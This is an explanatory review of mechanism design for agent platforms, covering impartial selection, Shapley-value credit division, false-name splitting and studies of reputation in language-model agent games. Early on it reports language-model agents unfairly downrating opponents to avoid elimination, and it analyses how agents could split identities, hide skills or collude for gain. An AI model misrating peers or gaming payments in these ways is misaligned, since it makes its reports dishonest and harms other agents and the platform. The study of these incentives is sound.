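*Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) reviews evidence that people mark down their rivals. In one study, employees gave lower grades to co-workers who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of others. In a laboratory experiment, people prepared letters for posting and then assessed one another's work. When the assessments decided who got a bonus, participants undercounted their peers' letters but relied more on lowering the quality ratings, which was less obvious. A code reviewer might similarly criticise a rival's design instead of claiming that a working program fails.

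Language models show a similar tendency, at least under strong pressure. In a version of Ma and colleagues' debate, the agents voted on whose proposal was worst. As agents were eliminated over the rounds, those remaining more often gave opponents bad evaluations to protect themselves. The results still roughly matched the models' positions on a public leaderboard, so the votes remained informative.

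The simplest solution is to give a place to every agent that meets a fixed standard. B then gains nothing if C's score falls. Olckers and Walsh describe an art competition in which participants marked down direct competitors when the winners had to split the prize, but not when any number of people could win and each received the same prize. But a software project usually has a limited budget, and each extra member may reduce what the others earn.

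### Impartial selection

If the number of places is fixed, the platform can use a rule under which an agent's report cannot affect its own chance of getting a place. Economists call such a rule impartial. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, propose a partition method. With two groups and an even number of places, it works as follows:

1. The platform divides the agents into two groups at random.
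2. It discards all ratings that agents gave to members of their own group.
3. It gives half the places to each group and fills them with the members that the other group rated highest.

If B and C are in the same group, B's rating of C doesn't count. If they are in different groups, they aren't competing for the same place. Either way, B loses nothing by giving C an 8.

The method sometimes chooses the wrong agents. The platform can divide the four agents into pairs in three equally likely ways. When A is paired with B or D, the places go to A and C, as they should. When A is paired with C, only one of them can get in, and the places go to A and B. The average quality of the chosen agents is therefore 8.33, slightly below the best possible 8.5. The platform also discards a third of the ratings, which matters more if the ratings contain honest mistakes.

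The loss can be much larger. Alon and colleagues study agents that nominate others, and they compare the total nominations of the chosen agents with the highest total that any set of the same size could have. With two groups, the method guarantees only a quarter of this highest total on average. Only nominations between groups count, and each nomination has a one in two chance of being one. If the best candidates are all in one group, they can take only half the places, which can halve the total again. As the number of places grows, the platform can use more groups and discard fewer nominations, so the expected total approaches the highest possible.

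*Optimal Impartial Selection*, by Fischer and Klimm, describes a rule for filling a single place. On average, the agent it selects has at least half as many nominations as the top agent. The rule puts the agents in random order and goes through them one at a time, keeping track of a leader. An agent replaces the leader if it has at least as many nominations from the agents before it, ignoring any from the leader. An agent's own nominations therefore count only once it can no longer win.

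No impartial rule can guarantee that the chosen agent will have, on average, more than half as many nominations as the most-nominated agent. Suppose A and B nominate each other. At least one of them, say A, has at most an even chance of being chosen. If A withdraws its nomination of B, A's chance must stay the same, even though A is now the only agent with a nomination.

### Why the selection needs some randomness

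Alon and colleagues prove that an impartial rule that always fills a fixed number of places without using chance must sometimes leave out every agent that has a nomination. So it can't guarantee any fraction of the best possible total of nominations.

Suppose such a rule always gives a place to an agent if it is the only one nominated. When nobody nominates anyone, two agents get no place. Call one of them D. Now let A, B and C each nominate either D or nobody, which gives eight combinations. D must get a place in the seven combinations where it has at least one nomination. A's own nomination can't affect whether A gets a place, so the combinations in which A gets one come in pairs that differ only in A's nomination. A therefore gets a place in an even number of combinations, and so do B and C. The total number of places filled over the eight combinations is then seven plus an even number,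 which is odd. But two places in each of eight combinations make 16, so the rule cannot exist.

In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) find a similar limit when there is one prize and each agent must nominate exactly one other. No impartial rule can both guarantee the prize to an agent that everyone else nominates and never give it to an agent that nobody nominates. Their partition method divides agents into districts. An agent nominated by a majority of its district is a local winner, and the prize goes to the local winner with the most nominations from agents that aren't local winners. If there are no local winners, the prize goes to an agent chosen in advance, even if nobody nominated that agent.

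A platform may be able to avoid this by leaving a place empty. For example, it could fill a single place only if one agent has more than half of the nominations. Then an agent can't get the place by withholding its nomination from a rival, because the threshold stays the same.

*Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) also improves the choice by using a prediction of which agent will have the most nominations. On the code platform, the prediction could come from the agents' performance records. If each agent makes one nomination, the rule puts the predicted agent last in the random order, so that nearly all its nominations count. The winner always has the highest number of nominations if the prediction is right, and at least half that number on average if it is wrong. Without a prediction, the random order achieves two thirds on average.

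Coalitions may also need particular combinations of skills, such as one programmer and one tester. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) gives an impartial rule for such cases, which also allows nominations to have different weights. The rule guarantees at least a quarter of the highest total nomination weight possible for a coalition that meets the requirements.

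### What impartial selection leaves unsolved

Under an impartial rule, B has no reason to mark C down or to rate C carefully. Olckers and Walsh note that agents are indifferent between honest and dishonest reports if they care only about their own place. The platform could add a payment for accuracy or a peer-prediction payment. It would have to cover the effort of checking, but not outweigh the 12 credits that B could otherwise gain by pushing C out.

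Impartiality also assumes that B doesn't care who else gets in. If B and D are partners, B may still help D by rating D's competitors unfairly. Alon and colleagues show that if even two agents can collude, a rule that protects against this can't guarantee much more than choosing at random. With 20 agents and two places, a random choice achieves 10% of the best total on average, and no such rule can guarantee more than 10.5%.

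Impartial selection also conflicts with rewarding honest reports with places, because a place can't be a reward for B's reports if they can never affect B's chance of getting one. The platform could resolve this by delaying the reward. B's rating of C would have no effect on B's chance of joining the current job. Once the ground truth became known, the rating's accuracy would enter B's reporting record, and an accurate rating would help B get later jobs.

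However, an unfairly low rating could also remain in C's record and help B when the two compete again. To prevent this, the platform could rank the candidates for a job using only ratings from agents that are not candidates for it. This would probably lose little information on a large platform, but in a specialised field with only a dozen agents, most of the qualified evaluators might be candidates themselves.

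### Newcomers without a record

An agent that gets a place can add to its record, which helps it get the next place. Small differences at the start can therefore become permanent. Suppose two new agents each succeed at 85% of jobs, and each job has one place. The platform chooses one agent at random for the first job, then always chooses the one with the higher score under the Beta rule, keeping the current holder if they tie. The first agent loses its place only if its failures ever outnumber its successes, which has a probability of 0.15/0.85, or 18%. In the other 82% of cases, the equally good second agent never gets a job.

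A better agent can be shut out in the same way. An established agent with 34 successes and 6 failures has a score of 0.83. A newcomer that would succeed at 95% of jobs starts at 0.5 and stays there because it gets no jobs. Li and colleagues likewise conclude from simulated conferences that basing eligibility on past acceptances favours incumbents.

This feedback also weakens the incentive to report honestly. Newcomers that never expect a place in a coalition have little reason to protect their records. Incumbents have a reason to underrate promising newcomers, because a bad rating does the most damage to a short record.

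A platform can break the cycle by reserving some places for trials. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed at 95% of jobs and the other half at 60%. The platform gives each newcomer five trial jobs and keeps it only if all five succeed, which would give it a score of 0.86. About 77% of the good newcomers pass, compared with 8% of the poor ones. Newcomers succeed at 77.5% of trial jobs on average, whereas the established agent would succeed at 85%, so each five-job trial causes an average of 0.375 extra failures. If an agent that passes replaces the established agent, the platform makes up for these failures after about 13 more jobs.

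Another option is for the platform to rank agents by their score plus two standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how uncertain the score is. A newcomer would then start at 1.08, ahead of the established agent at 0.95. If it failed its first job, it would drop to 0.80 and lose its place. This ranking directs trials to the agents the platform knows least about, but it also gives an agent with a bad record a reason to return under another name.

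Project leaders are unlikely to offer enough trials voluntarily, because each leader would bear the loss from a failed trial, while other leaders could hire the newcomers that did well. The platform may therefore have to require trial places or compensate leaders for the extra failures.

A newcomer can build a reporting record with less risk to projects than a performance record, because the platform can ask it to review changes whose quality is already known, where a wrong verdict does no harm. With the error rates in the code example, a careful and honest newcomer would reach a score of about 0.84 after 20 such reviews. That score would show that it can judge code, but would reveal little about how it would treat a rival, because it would have nothing to gain by lying in these reviews.

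## Dividing credit for joint work

When a coalition finishes a job, it has to divide the payment among its members. Each member's credit is its share in the value of the joint work. In some proposals, credit also means a balance that agents earn by making useful reports and can spend on the platform's services. Neither kind of credit automatically rewards honesty.

### Shares and spendable balances

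A share of the coalition's payment rewards an agent for anything that increases that payment. It therefore encourages honest reviews only if the client pays for programs that work, rather than for every program the reviewer approves.

A spendable balance rewards whatever the platform issues credits for. Suppose a review earns 1 credit and submitting a change costs 2 credits, which pay for two reviews. The number of credits in circulation stays constant, and an agent must review two changes for each one it submits. But an agent can approve two changes without reading them and spend the credits on reviews of its own work. To reward honesty, the platform has to make the payment for a review depend on its accuracy or on a peer-prediction score. In Jurca and Faltings's scheme, agents earn a separate currency when their reports match later ones, and they need it to buy information about partners.

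The incentive also depends on whether an agent has a use for more credits. If B has 50 credits and plans to submit only ten more changes, it needs only 20 credits, so it has no reason to care about gaining or losing one. The platform could let agents sell credits, but a careless reviewer could then buy back what it lost. The proposal for scientific reviewers mentioned earlier uses caps and expiry dates to limit hoarding, but a reviewer that has reached the cap gains nothing from another honest report. New agents have no credits with which to pay a penalty, and giving them free credits would give agents a reason to open new accounts.

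### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing the value of joint work is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the members join the coalition one at a time. Each receives the amount by which its arrival raises the value of the coalition's work, averaged over all possible orders of joining. For n members, agent i receives

(1/n!) × Σ [w(earlier members and i) − w(earlier members)],

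where w is the value that a group can produce and the sum runs over all n! orders.

If agents A and B produce 12 credits together and nothing alone, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 12. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each agent 6.

The Shapley value can reward honest reviewing if the platform can measure what a review adds. Suppose A's program is worth 4 credits on average without a review and 12 with an honest one, while B produces nothing alone. B adds 8 if it joins second and nothing if it joins first, so B receives the average, 4, and A receives the other 8. If B approves the program unread, the value stays at 4 and B receives nothing. But B receives only half of what its honest review adds, so it would still skip a review that cost it more than 4 credits or accept a bribe of more than 4.

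### One agent posing as two

An agent can increase its Shapley value by dividing its work among several identities. In the example where A and B produce 12 credits together, B could deliver half of its part from one account and half from another. The platform then counts three agents, all of them necessary. Each is last to join in a third of the orders, so each receives 4 credits. B therefore collects 8 credits and A collects 4, although both did the same work as before.

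Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, use this example with a total of 1 instead of 12. More identities bring B still more:

| Identities B uses | B's total | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 |

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies the same problem among firms that supply training data. If n agents are all necessary and one of them uses k identities, its payment is multiplied by nk/(n + k − 1). In a team of five that shares 12 credits, a second identity raises an agent's payment from 2.4 to 4, a larger proportional gain than in a team of two. Each further identity adds less than the one before, so even a small charge per identity limits the splitting. If each extra identity cost 0.5 credits, B would stop at four identities.

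An agent gains from splitting only if its identities appear to need each other. If B instead posed as two agents that could each do B's whole part, each identity would receive 2 credits and A would receive 8, so B's total would fall from 6 to 4. Two real agents that could each do the whole part have the opposite incentive, because they can raise their joint total from 4 credits to 6 by posing as one.

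Yokoo and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an agent can gain from false names is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty is weak protection, because B can easily see that it would earn more with two necessary accounts than with one.

### Rules that resist splitting

No rule can treat equally placed agents equally, pay out the full value and also make splitting unprofitable. Yokoo and colleagues prove this with the same example. Equal treatment and full payment require giving 6 credits each to two necessary agents and 4 each to three, so an agent that splits in two gets 8 credits instead of 6.

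The Banzhaf value does not always distribute the full payment. It averages an agent's contribution over all groups of the other agents, weighting each group equally. Two necessary agents still receive 6 credits each, but three receive only 3 each, because each adds value only when both of the others are present, which is true of one of the four possible groups. B therefore gets 6 credits with one identity or two, and would get 4.5 with three. But B's second identity still harms A, whose payment falls from 6 to 3, and leaves 3 credits unpaid. If the platform scaled the payments up to distribute all 12 credits, each of the three identities would receive 4, and B would again gain by splitting, receiving 8 credits instead of 6.

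Another option is to pay for skills instead of agents. Suppose the job needs design, coding and testing, and A can do the design while B can do the other two. The platform applies the Shapley value to the three skills, which gives 4 credits to each. B receives 8 credits no matter how many accounts it uses. Several agents can't gain by posing as one either, because the payment for a skill doesn't depend on who provides it. However, the rule doesn't treat agents equally, since B receives twice as much as A even though both are equally necessary.

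Under this rule, however, an agent may gain by hiding a skill. Suppose the job needs a design and one of two testing methods, and B knows both methods. The design earns 8 credits and each method earns 2, so B receives 4. If B declares only one method, that method becomes as necessary as the design, and B receives 6. The coalition still earns 12, but the other agents don't know that a second method is available if the first fails.

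The rule in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) removes this incentive. It first calculates the Shapley value of every skill that could be present, then divides the actual payment among the declared skills in proportion to those values. If B declares one testing method, the 12 credits are split in the ratio 8 to 2, so B receives 2.4. If B declares both, it receives 4. A drawback is that two equally necessary skills may earn very different amounts, as the design and the testing method do when B declares only one.

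Ohta and colleagues prove that a rule must sometimes pay for useless skills if it pays out the full value and never rewards hiding or splitting. Their example, scaled to 12 credits, has four skills: a, b, c and d. The work is worth 12 if it includes both a and b, or both c and d, and nothing otherwise. If only a, b and d are present, d is useless, so a rule that pays nothing for useless skills must give all 12 credits to a and b. When all four skills are present, an agent that has a, b and c could create this situation by hiding c, so it must receive at least 12 for declaring all three. The same argument applies to each of the four sets of three skills. Every skill belongs to three of these sets, so the four skills together must receive at least 4 × 12/3 = 16 credits, but only 12 are available.

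In random games with 3 to 12 skills, this rule's payments differed from the ordinary Shapley value by about 0.1 on average, on a scale where 1 means entirely different. That seems a small difference for a rule that resists both kinds of manipulation. The bigger problem is that the platform must know every possible skill and the value of every combination. The rule also assumes that agents can't claim skills they lack, because the work would expose them. A platform that infers skills from past results can't rely on this, since the attacker in Xia and Wang's test won phone tasks with a record from a note-taking app.

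In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) take the same approach to what they call shell company attacks in data markets, where a firm spreads its data over several subsidiaries. They calculate a Shapley value for each data point and give each firm the sum for the points it owns, so dividing the same points among more firms does not change their combined total. This method is harder to apply to code, which has no equally natural unit. If the platform treated each commit (a saved set of changes) as a unit, B could divide one commit into two.

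Lee and colleagues' method also assumes that the data stay the same, but a cheat may submit copies or slightly altered versions. Burnat and Davidson therefore group similar items and calculate payments for the groups instead of the accounts. In tests on artificial data, attackers that used copies and near-copies under several identities earned 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, but only 0.96 times under Burnat and Davidson's method. Their method doesn't detect an agent that divides different pieces of work among its accounts, as B did with the two halves of its part, because the pieces don't resemble each other. To detect that, the platform needs evidence about who owns the accounts.

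### Shares set by peer evaluation

All these rules require the platform to know what each combination of agents or skills could produce. Often only the members know who did what. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations*, let the members rate each other and pay them partly for honest ratings. In their example, four members share 100 credits:

1. Each member rates the contribution of every other member from 1 to 10. A gives B a 2, C a 9 and D a 6.
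2. The mechanism scales each member's ratings so that they add up to 100. A's ratings become 11.8, 52.9 and 35.3.
3. It adds up the scaled ratings that each member received and divides the total by four. This is the first part of the member's share.
4. It compares each rating with another member's rating of the same colleague. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a match scores 0.256 and a mismatch 0.074.
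5. From each score it subtracts the average score of other members that the rater can't influence, so that all the adjusted scores add up to zero.
6. It averages each member's adjusted scores, multiplies the result by a chosen weight, here 50, and adds it to the first part.

| Member | Share from ratings | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26.86 | 23.81 |
| B | 11.27 | 8.22 |
| C | 36.38 | 39.43 |
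| D | 25.49 | 28.54 |

A can't increase the first part of its share by giving everyone low ratings, because after scaling, its ratings only decide how 25 credits are divided among B, C and D. The second part is meant to make honesty strictly better than lying. The mechanism treats a rating of 6 as a forecast that another member will also give a 6 with probability 2/11, and each other rating with probability 1/11. These are the probabilities A should hold if it considered every rating equally likely before the job and then saw work worth a 6.

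This calculation assumes that members care only about their own expected share, start with no opinion of each other, and learn nothing about one colleague from the work of another. The second assumption is reasonable for strangers but conflicts with public reputation scores. If B's score leads everyone to expect a 9, a member that saw work worth a 7 may still conclude that a 9 is most likely to match the other members' ratings.

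If everyone else always gives a 10, A scores best by doing the same, as it would under other schemes that pay for agreement, although Carvalho and Larson conclude that honesty is best whatever the others report. An honest group doesn't score higher in total either, because the adjusted scores always add up to zero. Giving everyone a 10 is therefore an uninformative equilibrium that takes no effort, although members that contributed more than average lose by it.

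The reward for honesty is also small. With a weight of 50, an honest rating earns on average 0.28 credits more than a false one. A could increase B's share by about 7 credits by giving B a 10 instead of a 2, so B could easily pay A for the favour.

A larger weight makes such agreements less attractive but makes the shares depend more on luck. In the example, A and B each lose about 3 credits even though everyone is honest, because of the ratings that the mechanism happened to compare with theirs. With four members, a ten-point scale and 100 credits, no share can be negative if the weight is at most 12.5, but the paper's guarantee against collusion by pairs requires a weight of at least 16,638.

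These are worst-case limits, and the conflict was milder in simulations with 100 members. With a weight of 10, no shares were negative, but two members that gave each other top ratings still gained slightly on average. With a weight of 50, such pairs lost instead, but about six members had negative shares even when everyone was honest.

The scaling can also produce unfair results. In another of Carvalho and Larson's examples, both other members rate A higher than B, and B rates A higher than A rates B, yet A receives 9.24 credits and B receives 15.84. This happens because A gave the other two members the lowest possible rating, so its 3 for B became 60 credits after scaling, while B's 4 for A became 18.

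### Impartial division

The first part of Carvalho and Larson's rule is impartial, like the selection rules for places in coalitions, because a member's report can't change its own payment. But it pulls the shares towards equality. Suppose four members all agree that A deserves 70 credits and the others 10 each. A can't allocate anything to itself, so it divides its 25 credits equally among the other three. A receives 58.3 credits and the others receive 13.9 each.

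De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, avoid this by asking members only about the relative shares of the others. For example, B reports only how much A deserves compared with C. If one division agrees with all the reports, the rule must produce it, so A would receive its 70 credits in the case above.

With three members, only one impartial rule meets this requirement. A's part of the total is

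1/(1 + b + c),

where b is C's report of B's share divided by A's, and c is B's report of C's share divided by A's. Suppose the members agree that 12 credits should be divided 6, 4 and 2 among A, B and C. Then b = 2/3 and c = 1/3, so A receives half of the 12 credits. If C instead claims that B deserves ten times as much as A, A receives 1.06 and B receives 7.5. C still receives 2, and 1.44 credits are left over. The platform can't give the remainder to the members without breaking impartiality or the rule for unanimous reports.

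With four or more members, the full amount can be paid out. The working paper by de Clippel, Moulin and colleagues (2006) gives this method:

1. Divide the payment into as many equal parts as there are members. With 12 credits and four members, each part is 3 credits.
2. Assign a different member to each part and ignore that member's report when dividing it.
3. Calculate the other members' shares of the part with a formula like the one for three members, combining the reports about each pair.
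4. Give the remainder of the part to the assigned member.

A member can't affect its own share in any part. The platform ignores its report in the part where it is the assigned member, and its share in the other parts depends only on what others say about it.

In the working paper's simulations with honest but imprecise members, the arithmetic mean was the most accurate way to combine the reports about a pair in groups of more than four. The median was almost as accurate and gave much better protection against a member that wanted to harm another. However, the median needs enough reports to work. In a group of four, only two members can compare any given pair, so neither can outvote the other.

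De Clippel and colleagues assume that members care only about their own shares, so honest and false reports are equally good for them, as under impartial selection. Carvalho and Larson object that this leaves room for careless ratings and collusion. They cite a study of student teams in which some members agreed to give each other identical ratings, and in which gender and racial bias appeared to affect the ratings. Their honesty score addresses this but introduces the random gains and losses described above.

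### Designs for language-model teams

Two designs from 2026 apply ideas about shared rewards to teams of language-model agents. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, which they presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, use a public goods game. In such a game, everyone shares the benefit of each contribution, so agents may prefer to let others do the work. The agents take turns on one task. Each sees either the previous agent's output or all earlier outputs, and the last agent's output is the team's answer. Agent i receives

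Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)C − P × [C < T] + γ(cᵢ/T)C.

Here ℓᵢ is the cost of the agent's work, cᵢ is the quality of its output, and C is the quality of the final answer. The second term gives each of the n agents an equal share of the team's success, scaled by ρ. Every agent receives the penalty P if C falls below the threshold T. The last term, which is new, gives an agent a larger bonus for better work, provided that the team also does well.

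The paper proves that if ρ, P and γ are large enough, the game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent would want to deviate at any stage. In this equilibrium, every agent contributes and the answer reaches the threshold. The result is less impressive because the proof assumes that every agent's output has some positive quality and that ρ/n is larger than the cost of any further improvement. If an improvement by one agent raises the final score by the same amount, contributing would be worthwhile even without the new bonus. The rewards also don't divide a fixed payment, so a platform that used them would have to fund the bonuses.

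Liang and colleagues used the rewards to train a separate controller for each model, which steers how the model writes its output. The mixed team in their tests consisted of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B. These are the percentages of correct answers without and with the mechanism:

| Team | Outputs each agent sees | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Previous one | 72 → 78 | 79 → 93 |
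| Mixed | All earlier ones | 71 → 72 | 77 → 96 |
| Three copies of Qwen | Previous one | 71 → 78 | 77 → 94 |
| Three copies of Qwen | All earlier ones | 68 → 80 | 74 → 95 |

The gains on GSM8K look large partly because the teams scored poorly without the mechanism. A single Qwen3-8B model given a few worked examples scored 92% on GSM8K and 67% on MMLU. The order of the agents also mattered a lot. When the smallest model went last, the mixed team scored between 61% and 72% on GSM8K, even with the mechanism.

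The agents in this design don't report on each other. Each output is scored against correct answers or by a trained evaluator, so the agents have no opportunity to lie about its quality. The results are evidence that shared rewards can improve teamwork during training, but they don't show whether agents with different owners would judge each other honestly.

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, check before work begins whether a proposed coalition can do a job and pay its members. The coalition must meet six conditions:

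- Its members together have all the required skills.
- Each part of the job can go to an agent with the right skill.
- The parts fit together to produce a definite result.
- The reward for that result is finite and not negative.
- The reward covers the members' total costs, including communication.
- Some division of the reward covers each member's own costs.

The framework's last condition, called incentive compatibility, requires only that no member would do better by staying out, not that members report honestly. This condition follows from the fifth, because a reward that covers the total costs can always be divided to cover each member's costs.

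In a simulated network of 40 nodes, each offering some of five healthcare skills, the search found a coalition of three with costs of 4.51 and a reward of 8.25, leaving a surplus of 3.74. Yang and Zhu treat the members' skills and costs as known, so no member can misstate them. If members reported their own costs, any one of them could overstate its costs by up to 3.74 without causing the coalition to fail the test, and could claim the entire surplus as compensation.

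## Whether language-model agents respond to reputation

A good record can reward honesty only if agents consider others' records when dealing with them and their own when deciding how to behave. In Ellawela's Avalon games, agents with better reputations got more places on teams, but the experiment did not vary the reputations. Other studies compare groups of language-model agents with and without a reputation system, but they mostly measure cooperation in games rather than the honesty of reports. Their results range from a small effect to almost full cooperation.

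### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting agents to cooperate in social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but self-interest leads the players to defect. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a shared pool. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers gain by undercutting each other's prices. In the trust game, an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner, and the partner decides whether to share the returns.

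The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. The models made over 50,000 decisions in total, either in the plain games or under one of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again and see what each of them did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players get new partners every round and see what those partners did recently. A fuller version adds what the partners' earlier partners had done, and so on.
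- **Mediation:** Players propose and vote on a mediator, which then chooses actions for everyone who delegates to it.
- **Contracts:** Players propose and vote on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The average scores below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
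|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Reputation helped considerably in the trust game and not at all in the traveler's dilemma. Game theory doesn't predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms if further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under each, so the theory doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

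### Why reputation lagged

The models cooperated less when they saw the fuller records, although theory suggests that these should work better. Suppose B refuses to cooperate with a known cheat. Another agent can tell B from a cheat only if it sees the partner's record as well as B's.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before any model had a record, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected 50% to 100% of the time. Defection then spread, because models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. A good record did little to encourage cooperation, since models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. This comparison may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation after the first round.

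*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can work out what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history, use it to predict what the partner will do, and choose a response. The agents also had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of decisions under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. Tewolde describes the results as a starting point, not a general conclusion about reputation systems.

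In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to increase cooperation more when further rounds were less likely, even though a good reputation is then worth less. This raises doubts about whether the agents were protecting their reputations, and some of their cooperation may have had little to do with future benefits.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common. The score rose to 0.992 under repetition, 1.000 under mediation and 0.999 under contracts, and fell to 0.021 without a mechanism. They did not run this simulation for reputation, so their conclusion that selection strengthens cooperation doesn't extend to it. They presumably left reputation out because the simulation requires a payoff for each match-up of models, but under reputation a model's payoff depends on the whole series of partners it meets.

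Judging by the payoffs, selection could even have made free-riding worse in the public goods game. With the simpler reputation system, the Gemini models free-rode less than the others in the first round but earned about 1.01 points per round, compared with 1.22 for the Qwen model. Selection would therefore have replaced Gemini with Qwen at first.

### Agents that can cut ties

Reputation had a much larger effect in Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Their system, RepuNet, has agents describe one another's reputations in words and score them from −1 to 1. After an encounter, each agent updates its opinion of its partner and of itself, and decides whether to stay connected. If it is especially satisfied or dissatisfied, it can also gossip to another agent, which rates how credible the gossip is.

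Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played in three scenarios: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary programme to save energy, and an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise to share the returns. Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times and removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the cooperation rates over the last five rounds:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
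|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents evidently relied far more on their own experience than on gossip. In another prisoner's dilemma test, RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with a Qwen model and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described ten of these agents as altruistic and cooperative and the other ten as self-interested. Altruism alone can't explain the results, because cooperation collapsed without RepuNet and exceeded 50% with it. But the system asked agents to write down how others saw them, and an agent that has just described itself as trustworthy may act that way even if it gains nothing. The experiment can't separate this effect from a response to future rewards.

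### Public gossip between strangers

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested self-interested agents in a donation game, where one agent can pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. The two switch roles in the next round, but no pair meets twice, so nobody can return a favour directly. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient tells everyone what the donor did, using one of five tones that range from praise to harsh criticism.

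Suppose recipients report truthfully and nobody helps an agent that has ever refused to help. An agent that helps pays c now and receives b in the next round, which is worth γb now, where γ is its discount factor. An agent that refuses saves c but gets no more help. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. If help costs 1 credit and is worth 5, an agent should help if its discount factor is at least 0.2, and the experiments normally used 0.99.

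Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and results for the less cooperative models varied widely between runs.

The reasoning models responded to the incentives largely as the theory predicts. They mostly refused to help if they knew which round would be the last, even with gossip, and helped more when future rewards were worth more. This is better evidence that the consequences of their reputation influenced their choices than a high cooperation rate alone. The prompts explained how to find equilibria in such games. Without that explanation, DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini still cooperated fully, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2 cooperated less.

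Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that never helped and never gossiped. Agents running on reasoning models criticised it in 92.2% of encounters. This gossip made the groups much less willing to help the defector, but their other members continued to help one another.

### Learning what counts as good behaviour

In these studies, a language model decides how to judge others by reading about their conduct. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes COOPER, in which agents instead learn how to judge others through trial and error. Each agent starts by assigning everyone else a reputation of 0. One component combines the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours, another updates them after each interaction, and a third uses them to choose actions. Training adjusts all three to raise the agent's rewards, and nobody tells the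 agents which actions deserve a good reputation.

Song (2026), in *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems*, reports that COOPER sustained cooperation in simple games and grid worlds and adapted to partners that used their own reputation rules. This is evidence that agents trained for these games can develop a reputation rule from rewards alone, but it is not evidence that language models can. Song acknowledges that the method assumes truthful gossip and a fixed network of contacts.

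*Gossip Agents* (2026) uses similar agents but fixes the rule for judging behaviour and varies how widely opinions spread, from private opinions to a reputation shared by everyone. The agents average opinions, which makes them vulnerable to lies because a false opinion shifts the average as easily as an honest one.

### Why the results differ

The closest comparison is in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues used, the average score equals the share of cooperative choices, so agents cooperated 41% of the time with the simpler reputation system. Cooperation reached 93% with RepuNet.

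Some of this gap comes from timing. Tewolde and colleagues gave later rounds less weight, so the first three of 15 rounds account for about half the score. Ren and colleagues measured only the last five rounds, after agents had time to learn about one another. RepuNet's agents could also avoid defectors by cutting ties. In *CoopEval*, an agent had to play whichever partners it got, so its only defence against a defector was to defect too, which damaged its own record.

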